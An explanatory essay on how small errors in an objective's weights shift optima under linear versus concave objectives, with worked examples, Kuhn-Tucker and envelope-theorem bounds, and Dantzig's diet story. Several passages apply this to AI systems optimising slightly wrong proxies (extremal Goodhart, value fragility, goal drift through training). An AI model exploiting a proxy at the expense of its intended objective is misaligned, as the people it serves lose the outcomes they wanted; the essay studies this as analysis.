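# Corner solutions under linear utility and interior optima under strictly concave utility: what a small error in an objective costs

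## Two kinds of optimum and why the difference matters

An optimum is the best choice open to an agent, given its resources. When the agent has to divide a resource among several uses, the optimum can be at a corner or in the interior. At a corner optimum, the choice is at a vertex of the set of possible choices, which typically means that some uses get nothing and often that one use gets everything. At an interior optimum, every use gets something, and the agent cannot gain by shifting a little from one use to another. The kind of optimum depends largely on the shape of the function the agent maximises. Linear functions tend to give corner optima, while strictly concave functions, which have diminishing returns, usually give interior ones.

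The difference matters when the agent maximises a function that is slightly wrong. A manager may pay staff by a rough measure of good work, and an engineer may train an AI system on a rough measure of what its users want. A tiny error in the weights can move the whole resource from one use to another if the function is linear, but usually changes the division only slightly if the function is strictly concave. The resulting loss has to be assessed separately, because even a very large shift can lose little value under the correct function.

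### Objectives, budgets and marginal value

An objective is a function that assigns a number to every possible choice, with higher numbers for better choices. The feasible set contains all the choices that resources and other constraints allow. When the constraint is a limited sum of money, economists call it a budget, and the budget line is the outer edge of what the agent can afford. OpenStax's *Key concepts and summary*, part of an economics textbook, explains that relative prices determine the slope of that line.

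CORE Econ's *Doing the best you can*, a unit in another free textbook, has a worked example in which the scarce resource is time. Karim earns €30 an hour and divides the day between work and free time. Not working leaves 24 hours of free time and nothing to spend. Working 16 hours leaves 8 hours of free time and €480 to spend. On a graph with free time on the horizontal axis and spending on the vertical axis, the choices between these two form a downward-sloping straight line called the budget line. Every point on or below it is feasible.

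CORE Econ draws four indifference curves on the same graph. Karim values all the choices on a curve equally and prefers those on higher curves. The lowest curve cuts the budget line twice, at 21.9 hours of free time with €63 and at 9.5 hours with €435. Karim can do better than either by moving along the line towards the middle. The point halfway between them, 15.7 hours and €249, is also affordable and lies on a higher curve. The third curve touches the line at a single point, 17 hours and €210, without crossing it, and Karim can't afford any point on the fourth. So Karim does best by working seven hours a day, which is an interior optimum.

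Marginal value is the value that one more unit of a good adds. When Karim has 17 hours of free time, a little more is worth exactly the €30 an hour it costs him. At 9.5 hours it is worth more than that, and at 21.9 hours it is worth less. Likewise, at any interior optimum, each good yields the same marginal value per unit of cost, because otherwise the agent would gain by moving some spending from the good that yields less to the good that yields more.

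According to OpenStax, most economic decisions are not all-or-nothing. They become all-or-nothing if the indifference curves are straight. Suppose Karim earns €30 an hour and always values an hour of free time at €29, however many free hours Karim already has. Each hour of work then brings a gain of €1, so Karim works all 16 hours. If Karim values a free hour at €31 instead, Karim doesn't work at all. At exactly €30, any number of working hours is equally good. A €2 change in how Karim values an hour can therefore move Karim from one extreme to the other.

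### Linear, strictly concave and strongly concave objectives

A linear objective multiplies the amount of each good by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the hundredth unit of a good is worth as much as the first. Under a strictly concave objective, the marginal value of a good falls as its amount grows. If the value is the square root of the amount, for example, the first unit adds 1 and the hundredth adds about 0.05.

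The exact definitions compare mixtures. Take two different choices, *a* and *b*, and mix them in the proportions 1 − *t* and *t*, where *t* lies strictly between 0 and 1. An objective *V* is strictly concave if, for every such pair and every such *t*,

*V*((1 − *t*)*a* + *tb*) > (1 − *t*)*V*(*a*) + *tV*(*b*).

Under a strictly concave objective, a mixture of two different choices is always worth more than the same mixture of their values. Under a linear objective the two are equal, so mixing brings no advantage. *Convexity* (Sutherland, 2025) gives these definitions for convex functions, which curve the other way; a function is concave when its negative is convex.

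Strict concavity sets no minimum for the advantage of mixing, which may be positive and yet as small as one likes. Strong concavity does set one. Turning Sutherland's definition round for the concave case, an objective is strongly concave with curvature *m*, for some *m* above zero, if

*V*((1 − *t*)*a* + *tb*) ≥ (1 − *t*)*V*(*a*) + *tV*(*b*) + ½*m* *t*(1 − *t*)‖*a* − *b*‖²,

where ‖*a* − *b*‖ is the distance between the two choices. For an even mixture the last term comes to *m*/8 times the squared distance. For a smooth objective, *m* is a minimum rate at which marginal value falls, whatever direction the agent moves in.

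Every strongly concave function is strictly concave, but the reverse does not always hold, as Davenport and Romberg point out for the convex case in *Convergence of gradient descent*. The square root, for example, is strictly concave, but its marginal value falls at a rate of 0.25 per unit when the amount is 1, 0.00025 when it is 100, and 0.00000025 when it is 10,000. No fixed *m* above zero is a lower bound on that rate for all amounts, but *m* = 0.00025 works if amounts are capped at 100 units. A figure for curvature therefore means little without the range of amounts it covers. It also depends on the units of value: doubling an objective doubles *m* without changing any of the agent's choices.

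Strict concavity makes the analysis much easier because it rules out ties for the best choice, as long as any mixture of two feasible choices is also feasible. If two choices tied for best, a mixture of them would beat both. A linear objective allows ties. If two goods have equal weights and equal costs, for example, every division of the budget between them is equally good. Strict concavity does not guarantee an interior optimum, because the first unit of a good may be worth so little compared with the other goods that the agent does best to buy none of it.

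### A two-good example

Suppose that an agent has 100 units of some resource to split between two goods, *x* and *y*, and that a unit of either good uses up one unit of the resource. The weight on *x* is 0.49 and the weight on *y* is 0.51. In the linear version of the example, value is weight times amount:

0.49*x* + 0.51*y*.

In the square-root version, value is weight times the square root of the amount:

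0.49√*x* + 0.51√*y*.

Each of these is a true objective, the function that determines how good the outcome is. The agent maximises a slightly different function, a proxy that swaps the two weights, giving *x* 0.51 and *y* 0.49. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give a common reason for such a gap in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*: a regulator with incomplete knowledge has to act on a proxy for the true goal. A gap can also open if an agent starts with the right objective but its goals drift, for instance through further training.

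| Version | Best split under the true objective (*x*/*y*) | Best split under the proxy (*x*/*y*) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0/100 | 100/0 |
| Square-root | about 48/52 | about 52/48 |

Both rows have the same error of 0.02 on each weight, which moves all 100 units in the linear version and about four in the square-root version.

The loss is the true value of the best feasible choice minus the true value of the choice that the proxy led to. (This is narrower than the usual sense in machine learning, where "loss" means the quantity that training minimizes.) The loss can never be negative, and it is zero whenever the two choices are equally good, however far apart they are, so distance and loss need separate treatment. In the linear version, the agent loses little even though it ends up at the wrong end of the budget line, because a unit of *x* is worth nearly as much as a unit of *y*.

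Swapping the weights is a weight error, in which the proxy includes the right goods but gives them slightly wrong weights. Leaving a good out is a different mistake. If the proxy omitted *y*, the agent would put all 100 units into *x* in both the linear and square-root versions. Diminishing returns on *x* would not change this, because a unit of *y* would add nothing to the proxy.

### Extreme choices and slightly wrong values

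Two ideas from the AI safety literature are about what happens when a powerful agent maximises a proxy. One is extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy that tracked the true objective in ordinary conditions stops tracking it in the extreme conditions that maximising the proxy creates. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant list the extremal form as one of four.

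The shape of the objective matters here because an agent with a linear objective goes straight to an end of its budget line, far from the ordinary, mixed choices on which people mostly check a proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the problem to the difference between interpolating within data and extrapolating beyond them. It notes that typical outputs avoid the problem and that optimising too hard leads away from such outputs.

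Shape also matters because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short range. Someone who had seen only splits near 50/50 could fit a linear proxy to the square-root objective and find it accurate, but an agent that maximised this proxy would put everything into *y*. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar error in machine learning, where a model leaves out higher-order terms because they are small in the observed region, and selection then moves to regions where they are larger. A concave proxy gives limited protection. It tends to keep the split balanced, but with a budget of a million units, the amounts of both goods could still go far beyond anything observed.

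The other idea is that value is fragile. In *Value is Fragile*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goal system shaping it inherits human morals reliably and in detail. He argues that losing one dimension of value can be enough to cause this. For example, a mind with nearly all human values except boredom might replay a single optimised experience until the end of time.

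Not every small error destroys value. Swapping the weights in the square-root version, for example, barely changes the split. Yudkowsky also allows that value would survive some losses. In the story about the repeated experience, boredom is missing entirely rather than slightly underweighted, so the case is much closer to a proxy that omits *y* than to one that swaps 0.49 and 0.51. Whether fragility threatens a given objective therefore depends on the kind of error as well as on the curvature.

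In the essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that readers of Yudkowsky easily conclude that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong utility function tends to produce a valueless or horrible outcome, and that extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument for this conclusion. Carlsmith does not regard the argument as airtight and thinks its defenders need to say much more about when and why the correlation between the true and the slightly wrong function breaks down. Carlsmith also touches on curvature, noting that some human values may "saturate", so that further resources matter less to them after a certain point, and asks whether, if saturation helps with extremal Goodhart, people could make an AI's values saturate too.

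Anyone whose objective may be slightly wrong can first check whether the optimum is at a corner, then work out how far an error of a given size moves it and how much true value is lost as a result. The next step is to check whether the error really is small, or whether the proxy leaves out something important or fails at the extremes that maximising it produces. If the objective has too little curvature, the last step is to ask whether its designers can add some and what they would give up by doing so.

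## Finding out whether the optimum sits at a corner and how far it can move

A corner is optimal when the agent cannot gain by moving a little money from the goods it buys to a good it does not buy. Testing this only requires comparing the last unit of a good it buys with the first unit of one it does not. It takes a little more work to find how large an error would change the choice and how far the choice would then move.

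### Testing a corner

Suppose an agent has spent its whole budget on *x*. If it moves €1 from *x* to *y*, it loses *x*'s marginal value per euro at the full amount of *x* and gains *y*'s marginal value per euro at zero *y*. The agent should stay at the corner unless the gain is larger than the loss.

The Kuhn–Tucker conditions extend this comparison to any number of goods. Let *Vᵢ* be the marginal value of good *i*, *cᵢ* its cost per unit, and *λ* the value of one more unit of budget. At an optimum,

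*Vᵢ* = *λcᵢ* for every good the agent buys, and *Vᵢ* ≤ *λcᵢ* for every good it does not buy.

*You, the Kuhn-Tucker Conditions, and You* (Miller 2007) explains the Kuhn-Tucker conditions as a shortcut for problems in which amounts cannot be negative. If the agent buys some of a good at the optimum, neither a little more nor a little less of it would make the agent better off. For a good at zero, the conditions only require that buying a little would not help, because the agent cannot buy less. According to TU Berlin's *KKT Conditions and Water-Filling*, William Karush derived the conditions in a 1939 master's thesis that went largely unnoticed, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker rediscovered them in 1951.

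For a single budget and an objective that adds up a separate concave value for each good, the test runs as follows:

1. Divide the marginal value of each good by its cost per unit.
2. Put the whole budget into one good and work out the ratios at that point.
3. If no other good has a higher ratio at zero than the chosen good has at the full amount, this corner is an optimum.
4. If every corner fails, set the ratios equal for all goods and solve for the amounts. If an amount comes out negative, set it to zero and solve again for the rest.

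In the linear version of the two-good example, a unit of *y* always adds 0.51 and a unit of *x* always adds 0.49, so the corner with 100 units of *y* passes. In the square-root version, the marginal value of a good grows without limit as its amount approaches zero. Both corners therefore fail, and the agent has to equalise the marginal values. With a weight *p* on *x* and *q* on *y*, this means

*p*/(2√*x*) = *q*/(2√*y*), and so *x*/*y* = *p*²/*q*².

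Weights of 0.49 and 0.51 give a ratio of 0.2401 to 0.2601, which is the 48/52 split.

Miller warns that a point can satisfy the conditions without being an optimum. In an exercise from *7.4 Optimization with inequality constraints*, a teaching page for economists, the objective is *x* times *y*, where *x* and *y* are amounts of two goods that may add up to at most 6. The best choice is 3 of each, worth 9. But buying nothing, which is worth zero, also satisfies the conditions, because a little more of one good adds nothing while the other is at zero. If the objective is concave and every mixture of feasible choices is feasible, any point that satisfies the conditions is an optimum.

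### Why a linear objective leads to a vertex

Limits on money, time or land are often linear, and linear limits give the feasible set flat sides. If the set is also bounded, every point in it is a weighted average of its vertices. Under a linear objective, the point's value is the same weighted average of the vertices' values, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. At least one vertex is therefore optimal.

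In the two-good example, the vertices are 0/0, 100/0 and 0/100, worth 0, 49 and 51. A 30/70 split is a mixture of the last two, so its value, 50.4, lies between theirs. The same reasoning applies in reinforcement learning, where the vertices are policies (rules for choosing actions) that never randomise.

Bauer's maximum principle is more general. A continuous convex function on a closed, bounded set that contains all mixtures of its points always reaches its maximum at an extreme point, which is a point that is not a mixture of two others in the set. On a flat-sided set, the extreme points are the vertices. The principle covers linear functions, which are convex, and also increasing returns. If value were 0.49*x*² + 0.51*y*², for example, an even split of 100 units would be worth 2,500 and putting everything into *y* would be worth 5,100.

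If the feasible set is unbounded, a best choice may not exist. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025), a set of lecture notes, distinguishes linear problems with no feasible choice, those whose value can improve without limit, and those with a solution. If there is a solution and the feasible set has an extreme point, some extreme point is a solution.

A vertex can include more than one good. The number of goods with positive amounts at a vertex is at most the number of constraints, not counting the rule that amounts cannot be negative, so a single budget allows only one. In an example from *14.6 Sensitivity Analysis*, a teaching page on linear optimisation, Farmer Jean has two constraints, a budget of $100 and 200 plots of land. A parsnip costs $0.20 to grow and brings a profit of $0.15, while a kale plant costs $0.70 and brings $0.40, and each takes one plot. The best plan is 80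 parsnips and 120 kale plants, which uses all the money and land and makes $60. This plan is still a vertex even though it includes both crops, and it can still jump when the profits change.

### Where "linear means corner, concave means interior" goes wrong

Some strictly concave objectives have corner optima. Take 0.9 ln(1 + *x*) + 0.1 ln(1 + *y*), where ln is the natural logarithm and both goods cost 1 per unit. With a budget of 5, spending everything on *x* leaves *x* with a marginal value of 0.9/6, or 0.15. The marginal value of *y* at zero is 0.1, so the best choice is to buy no *y*. With a budget of 100, the marginal value of *x* at the corner would be about 0.009, below 0.1, and the best split is 90.8 of *x* and 9.2 of *y*. The optimum leaves the corner once the budget exceeds 8, the point where the two marginal values are equal. The square root has no such threshold because its marginal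 value grows without limit as the amount of a good approaches zero.

Engineers deal with the same kind of objective when they divide a transmitter's power among several channels. They call this water-filling because the solution looks like water settling over an uneven floor. In *Water Filling in Communications*, Gowers, Hill and colleagues solve a case with one unit of power and three channels whose floors are at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The channels get 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133 units, which brings all three to the same level. With 0.6 units of power or less, the channel with the highest floor would get nothing, and with 0.2 or less, only the channel with the lowest floor would get any.

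A corner under a strictly concave objective can also be very stable. With the budget of 5 and weights that still add up to 1, the agent spends everything on *x* as long as the weight on *x* is at least 6/7, or about 0.857. An error of 0.04 in the weight therefore does not change the choice. If the weight falls to 0.85, *y* gets just 0.05 units, so the agent leaves the corner gradually rather than jumping to the other end.

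Linear objectives can also have interior optima if the feasible set is curved. Suppose an agent maximises 0.49*u* + 0.51*v*, where *u* and *v* are non-negative and *u*² + *v*² is at most 100. The best choice is about 6.93 of *u* and 7.21 of *v*. Swapping the weights swaps these amounts, so the choice barely moves. This is the square-root version of the two-good example in other units, with *u* standing for √*x* and *v* for √*y*. Whether the curvature appears in the objective or in the feasible set depends on how one measures the goods, so the test has to cover both.

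*Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) draws the same contrast. On a flat-sided set, the choice is generally discontinuous at weights for which several choices are best, while on sets with enough curvature it is better behaved. *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (2019) proves that on a strongly convex set, whose boundary curves everywhere at some minimum rate, a change in the weights moves the choice by a limited amount, except when the weights are close to zero. On the quarter disc, for example, an error of 0.02 on each weight hardly moves the choice when both weights are near 0.5, but could move it to one end of the curve if both were near 0.005.

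An objective can be curved and still have its optimum at a corner. The function log(*px* + *qy*) flattens out as *px* + *qy* grows, but it rises whenever that total rises, so the same choice maximises both. Swapping weights of 0.49 and 0.51 therefore moves all 100 units, just as it does without the logarithm. By contrast, *p* log *x* + *q* log *y* applies the logarithm to each good separately, and the agent divides the budget 49/51.

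Curvature in the total affects decisions about risk. An agent that maximises log(*px* + *qy*) is risk-averse in resources, so it prefers 100 units for certain to an even chance of 50 or 150. But it would still spend all 100 units on a single good. If two choices have the same total, so does every mixture of them, so mixing brings no advantage and the function is not strictly concave in *x* and *y*. To find out whether an objective protects against jumps between goods, one therefore has to check how marginal values change when the agent replaces one good with another, not only when it gets more of everything.

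Indivisible goods make the optimum jump whatever the shape of the objective. Suppose *x* and *y* come only in blocks of 60 units and the agent can afford a single block. Under the square-root objective, a block of *y* is worth 3.95 and a block of *x* 3.80, so the agent buys *y*. If the weights are swapped, the agent switches all 60 units from *y* to *x*. Because the objective is strictly concave, 30 units of each would be worth more than either block, at 5.48, but the agent can't buy half a block.

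### How much error a vertex can withstand

Each vertex is optimal for a range of weights, and the choice switches only at the edge of that range. In the farming example, the plan of 80 parsnips and 120 kale stays optimal as long as the profit on a parsnip is between about $0.114 and $0.40. The range for the profit on a kale plant is $0.15 to $0.525. Cutting the profit on kale by 10 cents, from $0.40 to $0.30, leaves the plan unchanged, but cutting the profit on parsnips by 5 cents, from $0.15 to $0.10, makes Jean drop parsnips and grow about 143 kale. The two plans tie when the profit on a parsnip is about $0.114.

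These ranges assume that only one profit changes. If the profit on parsnips falls to $0.12 while the profit on kale rises to $0.50, each is still within its own range. But the original plan now makes $69.60, while growing only kale makes about $71.43, so Jean should switch.

The calculation is simpler with a single budget and equal unit costs. If each weight may be wrong by up to *e*, the choice cannot change as long as the best good's weight exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2*e*. In the two-good example, the difference is 0.02, so an error of 0.009 on each weight cannot change the choice, but the error of 0.02 on each weight does. If unit costs differ, the same comparison applies after dividing each weight and its error by the good's unit cost.

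With more goods and limits, it helps to picture the space of possible weights. *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) divides this space into cells, one for each vertex, containing all the weights for which that vertex is best. Cells of adjacent vertices meet at a wall, where the two vertices tie. An error in the weights changes the choice only if it crosses a wall, and the choice then moves the full distance between the two vertices.

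A small error can move the weights across a wall only if the correct weights lie close to that wall. If the correct weights come from a smooth distribution, halving the error therefore roughly halves the chance that the optimum jumps to another corner, but it does not shorten the jump. This is why a linear system can seem reliable for a long time and then change abruptly. Predicting what will happen requires knowing both the size of the error and how close the leading options are in value.

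### What remains continuous

Berge's maximum theorem, which Claude Berge proved in 1959, assumes that the objective changes continuously with the choice and the weights. It also assumes that the feasible set is closed, bounded and nonempty, and that it either stays fixed or changes continuously with the weights. Under these conditions, the value of the best choice changes continuously with the weights, and the set of best choices is upper hemicontinuous, which still allows the best choice itself to jump.

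Upper hemicontinuity means that if the weights approach a limit and the best choices along the way also approach a limit, that limiting choice is among the best at the limiting weights. This property allows the set of best choices to grow suddenly at a tie. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, which proves the theorem, illustrates this with a set that contains only 0 for every *t* below 1 and the whole interval from 0 to 1 when *t* equals 1.

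The linear two-good example behaves in the same way. As the weight on *x* rises, the only best choice is 0/100 until the two weights are equal, when every split is best. The maximum value changes continuously through the tie even though the choice jumps to 100/0, so a large move in the choice doesn't necessarily lose much value.

If each set of weights has only one best choice, upper hemicontinuity becomes ordinary continuity, and the choice cannot jump as the weights vary continuously. A strictly concave objective ensures that the best choice is unique when every mixture of feasible choices is feasible.

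The theorem fails if the feasible set changes abruptly. With the blocks of 60 units, lowering the budget from 60 to 59.99 leaves the agent unable to buy anything, and the best value falls from 3.95 to zero. *Stochastic Lipschitz Dynamic Programming* (2019) gives a similar example in which the best value jumps as a limit shifts, with a linear objective over two joined flat-sided sets.

### A bound on how far the choice moves

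Continuity ensures that a sufficiently small error moves the choice very little, but it doesn't determine how small the error must be. Strong concavity gives a bound. If the true objective has curvature of at least *m* and the proxy's marginal values are wrong by at most *e*, the choice moves by at most *e*/*m*.

To derive this, let *V* be the true objective and *U* the proxy, with best choices *a* and *b*. Write ∇*V*(*a*) for the list of marginal values under *V* at *a*. Every mixture of feasible choices has to be feasible, so the agent can move a little way from *a* towards *b* or from *b* towards *a*. Neither step can be an improvement under the objective that the starting point maximises. In symbols,

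∇*V*(*a*)·(*b* − *a*) ≤ 0 and ∇*U*(*b*)·(*b* − *a*) ≥ 0.

Strong concavity means that marginal value along the line from *a* to *b* falls at a rate of at least *m*, which gives

(∇*V*(*a*) − ∇*V*(*b*))·(*b* − *a*) ≥ *m*‖*b* − *a*‖².

The term with ∇*V*(*a*) is zero or negative, so leaving it out can only make the left side larger. The term with ∇*U*(*b*) is zero or positive, so adding it can only do the same. This leaves

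(∇*U*(*b*) − ∇*V*(*b*))·(*b* − *a*) ≥ *m*‖*b* − *a*‖².

The difference between the two lists of marginal values has length at most *e*, so the left side is at most *e*‖*b* − *a*‖. Dividing by *m*‖*b* − *a*‖ gives ‖*b* − *a*‖ ≤ *e*/*m*. If *a* and *b* are the same choice, the bound holds because ‖*b* − *a*‖ is zero.

The argument is standard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) starts from the same inequalities in a proof about models whose deployment changes the data they are used on, and *Optimization with First-Order Surrogate Functions* (2013) states the bound as a lemma. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) assumes only a growth condition, which requires value to fall at least quadratically with distance from the best choice. The bound then doubles to 2*e*/*m*.

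The bound requires the true objective to have a curvature of at least *m* over a range that includes both choices, but the proxy does not have to be concave. *e* must also be at least as large as the error in marginal values at the choice the proxy leads to. An error that was small for ordinary choices may be much larger there.

In the square-root version of the two-good example, the proxy gives a 52/48 split. At that point it overstates the marginal value of *x* by about 0.0014 and understates that of *y* by about the same amount, so *e* is about 0.0020. For amounts up to 100, *m* is about 0.00012, so the bound is about 16. The actual distance is about 5.7, because moving four units from one good to the other changes both amounts by four. If both amounts are known to stay between 40 and 60, *m* rises to about 0.00026 and the bound falls to about 7.6.

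Some objectives reach the bound exactly. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues smooth a linear choice by adding a penalty of *λ*/2 times the squared distance from a reference point, which gives the objective a curvature of *λ*. In the linear two-good example, with 50/50 as the reference point and *λ* = 0.001, the best split is 40/60. Swapping the weights changes it to 60/40, a distance of 28.3, which equals *e*/*m*. If *λ* is 0.0002 or less, the penalty is too weak to keep the agent away from the corners, and the swap moves all 100 units. So even under a strongly concave objective, the choice can move from one corner to the other if the curvature is small compared with the error.

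Changing the exponent in the square-root example has a similar effect. Suppose value is *px*ʳ + *qy*ʳ, where *r* lies between 0 and 1. Equalising the marginal values gives

*x*/*y* = (*p*/*q*)^(1/(1 − *r*)).

For the square root, *r* = 0.5 and the exponent on the right is 2. When *r* is 0.99, the exponent is 100, which greatly magnifies a slight difference between the weights.

| *r* | Split under the true weights (*x*/*y*) | Split with the weights swapped (*x*/*y*) | Units moved |
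|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48/52 | 52/48 | about 4 |
| 0.9 | 40/60 | 60/40 | about 20 |
| 0.99 | 2/98 | 98/2 | about 96 |
| 1 (linear) | 0/100 | 100/0 | 100 |

Every row but the last has a strictly concave objective and an interior optimum. With *r* = 0.99, however, the agent behaves almost as if its objective were linear. An interior optimum is therefore not enough to show that the choice is stable, and one also has to compare the curvature with the error.

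### The diet problem

Diet planning is a well-known example of a problem with a solution at a vertex. In *The Cost of Subsistence* (1945), the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest way to get enough of nine nutrients from a list of 77 foods. The cost and the nutrient requirements are both linear in the amounts of food, so there is a cheapest diet at a vertex, with at most nine foods. Stigler knew of no direct method for finding it, so he used trial and error and arrived at a diet for 1939 of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. By 1944 evaporated milk and navy beans had become more expensive, and his new diet replaced both.

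The mathematician George Dantzig developed a general way of solving such problems in 1947, the simplex method, which moves from one vertex to a neighbouring one until no neighbour is better. Dantzig described its first large test in a 1990 essay, *The Diet Problem*, which the blog Conversable Economist quotes. In the fall of 1947, Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards had nine clerks work through Stigler's data with hand-operated desk calculators. The problem had 9 equations and 77 unknowns, and the clerks needed about 120 man-days to solve it. The optimal diet cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than Stigler's.

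In the early 1950s, when Dantzig worked at the RAND Corporation, his doctor advised him to lose weight. Dantzig decided to let a computer plan his meals. He limited himself to 1,500 calories a day and looked for the diet that would make him feel fullest. He used a linear measure of fullness, the weight of each food minus the weight of its water. He then entered data on more than 500 foods into RAND's IBM 701.

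The first menu seemed odd but possible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. The data listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so every extra gallon counted towards fullness. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it. The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day, because the requirements had no upper limit on salt. He tried four cubes in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. He set a limit of three cubes a day, and the next menu included two pounds of bran. After he limited bran as well, the new menu was almost the same but had two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead. His wife, Anne, then put him on her own diet, based partly on the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

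Ruling out one absurd food at a time did not make the menus moderate, because the objective was still linear. Each new limit removed the old vertex, but the best remaining vertex also had an extreme amount of something. Diminishing returns on each food would have tended to spread the diet over more foods, but would not have corrected the entry for vinegar or set a limit on salt.

Nutrition researchers still face this problem when they design healthier or more sustainable diets. Many now look for the diet that differs least from what people already eat. *Can micronutrient requirements be met by diets from sustainable sources*, a review of such studies, reports that linear programming tends to make large changes to a few foods. Some researchers therefore recommend minimising the sum of squared changes, which tends to make small changes to many foods.

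*Development of healthy and sustainable food-based dietary guidelines for the Netherlands* gives the arithmetic behind this choice. Changing three food groups by 20 grams each and changing one group by 60 grams both total 60 grams, so a linear measure rates them equally. The squares add up to 1,200 in the first case and 3,600 in the second. *Nutritionally adequate, healthy, and climate-friendly diets following the Nordic Nutrition Recommendations 2023*, a Norwegian study of 53 food groups, also uses squared changes to discourage large departures from the current diet.

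Squaring the changes has a drawback if the current diet lacks something people ought to eat. The review cites a Danish study in which people ate only 1 gram of legumes a day, and the optimised diet did not raise that amount. The review suggests that researchers who want more legumes in the diet add a separate requirement for them.

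## Calculating how much value a small error costs

When the true weights change slightly, the best attainable value can change too, even for an agent that always chooses perfectly. The envelope theorem describes this change. People often confuse the theorem with a separate result about how far an agent falls short of the best attainable value when it chooses with the wrong weights.

### How the best attainable value changes

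In the square-root version of the two-good example, the true weights are 0.49 on *x* and 0.51 on *y*, and the best split is about 48/52, which has a value of 7.0725. If the true weight on *x* rises to 0.50 and the agent keeps the old split, the value rises by 0.01 times √48, or 0.0693. Moving to the new best split, about 49/51, adds another 0.0004.

Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, calls these the direct effect and the indirect effect. For very small changes the indirect effect is negligible, so the best attainable value changes at the same rate as the value of a fixed choice. If *V*\* is the best attainable value and *p* is the weight on *x*, then

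d*V*\*/d*p* = √*x*,

where *x* is the amount in the best split. This is the envelope theorem. The name comes from a graph with the weight *p* on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis. Each fixed split gives a straight line, and the best attainable value follows the upper edge, or envelope, of all these lines.

The usual explanation relies on the first-order condition. At an interior optimum, both goods yield the same marginal value per dollar, so shifting a little spending from one to the other has almost no effect on total value.

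According to Sinander, envelope theorems entered economics through the theories of the consumer and the firm, in work by Harold Hotelling (1932), René Roy (1947) and Ronald Shephard (1953). For a firm, the theorem implies that when the price of its product rises slightly, its maximum profit rises at a rate equal to the quantity it sells. The firm may also produce more at the higher price, but that adjustment adds very little profit when the price increase is small.

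Standard versions of the envelope theorem assume that the agent can vary its choice smoothly. *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) shows that the same formula holds for any set of choices, wherever the best attainable value has a derivative. The formula applies even when goods come only in blocks of 60 units and the agent can afford one block. As long as a block of *y* is the better buy, raising the weight on *y* by 0.01 raises the best attainable value by 0.01 times √60, or about 0.077.

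The formula also holds in the linear version, except where the two weights are equal. The best attainable value in this version is 100 times the larger weight. If the weight on *y* stays at 0.51 and the weight on *x* rises from 0.49, the best value stays at 51 until the weights are equal, then rises by 1 for every 0.01 added to the weight on *x*. The graph has a kink where the weights are equal, so the best value has no derivative there.

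With an arbitrary set of choices, very small moves may not exist, so the usual first-order condition may not make sense. Milgrom and Segal therefore gave up the traditional explanation of the envelope formula. Sinander restores it with a first-order condition that adds up the effects of small shifts over a range of parameter values, and proves that this condition is equivalent to the envelope formula under mild assumptions.

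A bad choice rule can satisfy the envelope formula, as one of Sinander's examples shows. An agent picks a number *x* between 0 and 1 and receives *x* times *t*, where *t* is also between 0 and 1. The best rule is to always pick 1. Always picking 0 is the worst rule, but it also satisfies the formula, because the payoff is then zero for every *t* and changing *t* has no direct effect on it.

### What the agent loses by using the wrong weights

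Small changes in the weights can matter even when the envelope theorem applies. When the weight on *x* rises from 0.49 to 0.50, the best attainable value goes up by about 1%. The agent gains only 0.0004 by adjusting its split, which is also the amount it loses if it keeps using 0.49 after the true weight has become 0.50.

This loss is second-order, meaning it is roughly proportional to the square of the error when the error is small. If the true weight rises to only 0.495, the error is half as large and the loss is about a quarter as large, at 0.00009. A first-order effect is proportional to the error, so halving the error halves the effect.

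The second-order loss result also depends on the first-order condition. Value along the budget line has zero slope at an interior optimum, so a small move along the line away from the optimum reduces value in proportion to the square of the distance moved. That distance is roughly proportional to the error in the weights, so the loss is roughly proportional to the square of that error.

The slope of the objective need not be zero at a vertex. In the linear version, each unit that the agent moves from *y* to *x* reduces value by the same 0.02. The squared-error rule therefore no longer applies once an error makes the choice jump to another vertex.

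### One inequality for both shapes

A single inequality bounds the loss in both cases. Let *V* be the true objective, with best choice *a*, and let *U* be the proxy, with best choice *b*. Let *d* be the distance between *a* and *b*. Suppose that every mixture of feasible choices is feasible, that *V* is concave with curvature of at least *m* (which can be zero), and that the proxy's marginal values at *b* are wrong by at most *e*.

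A concave function never rises above a straight line (or plane) that touches it at *b*. With curvature *m*, it falls below that line by at least *m*/2 times the squared distance from *b*. At the point *a*, this means

*V*(*a*) ≤ *V*(*b*) + ∇*V*(*b*)·(*a* − *b*) − (*m*/2)*d*².

Since *b* is the best choice under the proxy, ∇*U*(*b*)·(*a* − *b*) is zero or negative. Subtracting it from the right-hand side can therefore only make that side larger. Moving *V*(*b*) to the left then gives

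*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*) ≤ (∇*V*(*b*) − ∇*U*(*b*))·(*a* − *b*) − (*m*/2)*d*².

The left side is the loss. The two lists of marginal values differ by at most *e*, so

loss ≤ *e*·*d* − (*m*/2)*d*².

If the true objective is linear, *m* is zero and the loss is at most *e* times *d*. The distance *d* cannot exceed the width of the feasible set (the largest distance between any two feasible choices), so the loss is at most *e* times that width, even if the choice jumps abruptly.

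If *m* is positive, the right side is largest when *d* = *e*/*m*, which gives

loss ≤ *e*²/(2*m*).

This is the second-order result with an explicit constant. If *e*/*m* is greater than the width of the feasible set, the agent cannot move that far, and using the full width as *d* gives a tighter limit. When *m* is very small, this limit is almost the same as the one for a linear objective.

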